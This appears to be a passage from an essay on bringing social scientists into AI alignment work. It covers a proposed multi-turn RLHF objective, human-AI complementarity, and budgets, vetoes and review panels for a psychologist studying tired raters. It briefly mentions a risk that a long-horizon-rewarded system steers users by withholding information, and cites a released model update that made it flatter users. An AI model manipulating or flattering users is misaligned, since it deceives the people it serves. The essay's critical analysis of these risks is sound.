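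Participants most often named the lack of a theory of human-AI interaction as the barrier to progress. They also complained that companies keep data on how people use AI at work to themselves, and that standard measures, shared datasets and long-term studies are scarce. The barriers that Chen and colleagues list don't include pay, careers or authority, the main difficulties at Viseu's laboratory, so participants seem not to have raised them. The organisers had asked about progress on the topic, not about participants' own jobs, and people whose employers object to such work were probably less likely to attend.

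The main product is a new way to state the goal of training. Where ordinary RLHF scores each answer separately, Chen and colleagues propose to maximise a sum over a whole series of exchanges:

Σₜ *r*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ; history)

Here *x*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *h*ₜ is what the person does, *a*ₜ is what the AI system does, and the reward *r* also depends on everything that happened before.

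Suppose a writer revises her short story over four rounds with a chatbot, and *r* is the quality of the draft after each round, out of 10. With a kind chatbot, *r* stays at 4, for a total of 16. With a frank one, *r* is 5, then 6, then 7 for the last two rounds, for a total of 25. A rater who compares only each chatbot's first answer may choose the kind one. The frank one scores higher under the formula because the total includes the writer's later revisions.

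Chen and colleagues also define complementarity as a person and an AI system doing better together than either would alone. If a writer would score 6 alone and a chatbot 5, a joint score of 7 meets the definition, but 5.5 does not, because the writer would do better without the chatbot. The researchers cite studies in which people with AI help did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, unless someone had deliberately organised the collaboration.

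Someone still has to measure *r*, which is hard for a short story and much harder for a year of office work. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a system rewarded for long-run results may learn to steer the person, for example by withholding information to make her more sceptical. They reply that such risks make research more necessary. That is a good reason to study the method but not to use it yet, and the paper contains no experiment.

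Earlier social science research on trust and teamwork supplied the idea that people adjust to a partner over time, and ML researchers put that idea in a form that a developer could try to optimise. The workshop therefore came closer to the synthesis mode than the other cases did. Getting from the meeting to the paper took ten months.

### Choices for a joint project

The company with the tired raters would have several decisions to make if it wanted to hire a psychologist and use her work well. There seem to be no outcome data from alignment research on any of these decisions. The available evidence comes from single cases and other fields.

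Many people in alignment will object that each choice slows down urgent work. Irving, for one, thinks progress is too slow. But some delays have nothing to do with mixing disciplines. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening for applications to announcing its grants, and this was the same for theorists and psychologists.

The company could let the psychologist help frame the question before anyone finalizes the rating form. The workshop on human-AI workflows did something similar with its survey and its pairs of leaders. Including her may not be enough, since teams tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows, according to research cited by Chen and colleagues. A lone psychologist among engineers knows things the others don't, so it would help if everyone wrote down their view of the problem before they met.

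Suppose this joint framing takes six weeks. Without it, the company might discover that the form lacks something essential and have to repeat 26 weeks of data collection. The joint framing saves time on average if the chance of having to repeat the collection is above 6/26, or about 23%. For a pilot study that takes only eight weeks to repeat, the chance would have to be above 75%. The objection about speed is therefore much stronger for a quick pilot than for a dataset on which several models will depend.

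She may also need a budget that the engineers don't control, as Viseu recommended after her years in the nanotechnology laboratory. Holders of Alignment Project grants have this to some extent, because their money does not come from the team they advise. However, UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their milestones. Interviewing 20 raters by June is a good milestone, but finding out what raters think the question means is hard to schedule. The drawback of a separate budget is that she may spend it on something the company can't use.

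A veto would go further, and none of these projects appears to have given one to social scientists. The best argument for a veto is the update that made OpenAI's model flatter users, which OpenAI released despite its testers' doubts. Those testers were model designers, so the case supports giving power to people with doubts, whatever their discipline. A company racing its competitors would probably refuse an unlimited veto, perhaps rightly, because one person's suspicion could hold back a useful product for months. It could instead let the psychologist delay a launch once, for up to two weeks, while the company runs a test she specifies. That would limit the delay and still give her more power than OpenAI's testers had.

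Reviewers from both fields should judge the proposal, because a panel of ML researchers may miss a badly designed experiment and a panel of psychologists may miss that nobody could use the result in training. Interdisciplinary proposals did worse in the Australian grants, which suggests that ordinary panels are not good enough but doesn't explain why. If each of two panels independently approves 30% of proposals, 9% pass when both must approve and 51% pass when one approval is enough. Requiring both approvals would put interdisciplinary proposals at a greater disadvantage. A funder could instead let either panel put a proposal forward and ask the other only to check for serious errors. The panels can read at the same time, so using two mainly adds work for reviewers rather than delay.

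Publishing in both fields protects the psychologist's career. Like the more productive scientists in Leahey and colleagues' study, she could write separate articles, one on the experiment for a psychology journal and one on the corrected reward model for an ML conference. Writing two articles takes time, but the company can change its form before either appears.

Access to models is the easiest thing to provide, but she often needs something else. The Alignment Project offers computing power and credits for using commercial models, which is enough for the psychological tests described earlier. To study the tired raters, however, she needs the preference data, with the order of the answers and the time each rater took, and a chance to talk to the raters. A company has to protect its trade secrets and its users' privacy, and removing sensitive details from the records takes staff time. AISI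 already wants researchers to develop tools that hide such details from people who audit AI systems, and a company could try the same tools on data for outside researchers.

Fieldwork needs the most time. Amii's grants last one year, with the option of a second, and the ELLIS Institute's lasts two, but Viseu spent three years at Cornell. The objection about speed is strongest here, because a company may replace its model several times before a fieldworker has finished. She can partly answer it by studying things that change more slowly, such as how supervisors treat raters who work slowly. She can also report every few months instead of saving everything for a book. If she learns in her second month that raters skip fact-checking to keep up, the company can use that finding immediately.
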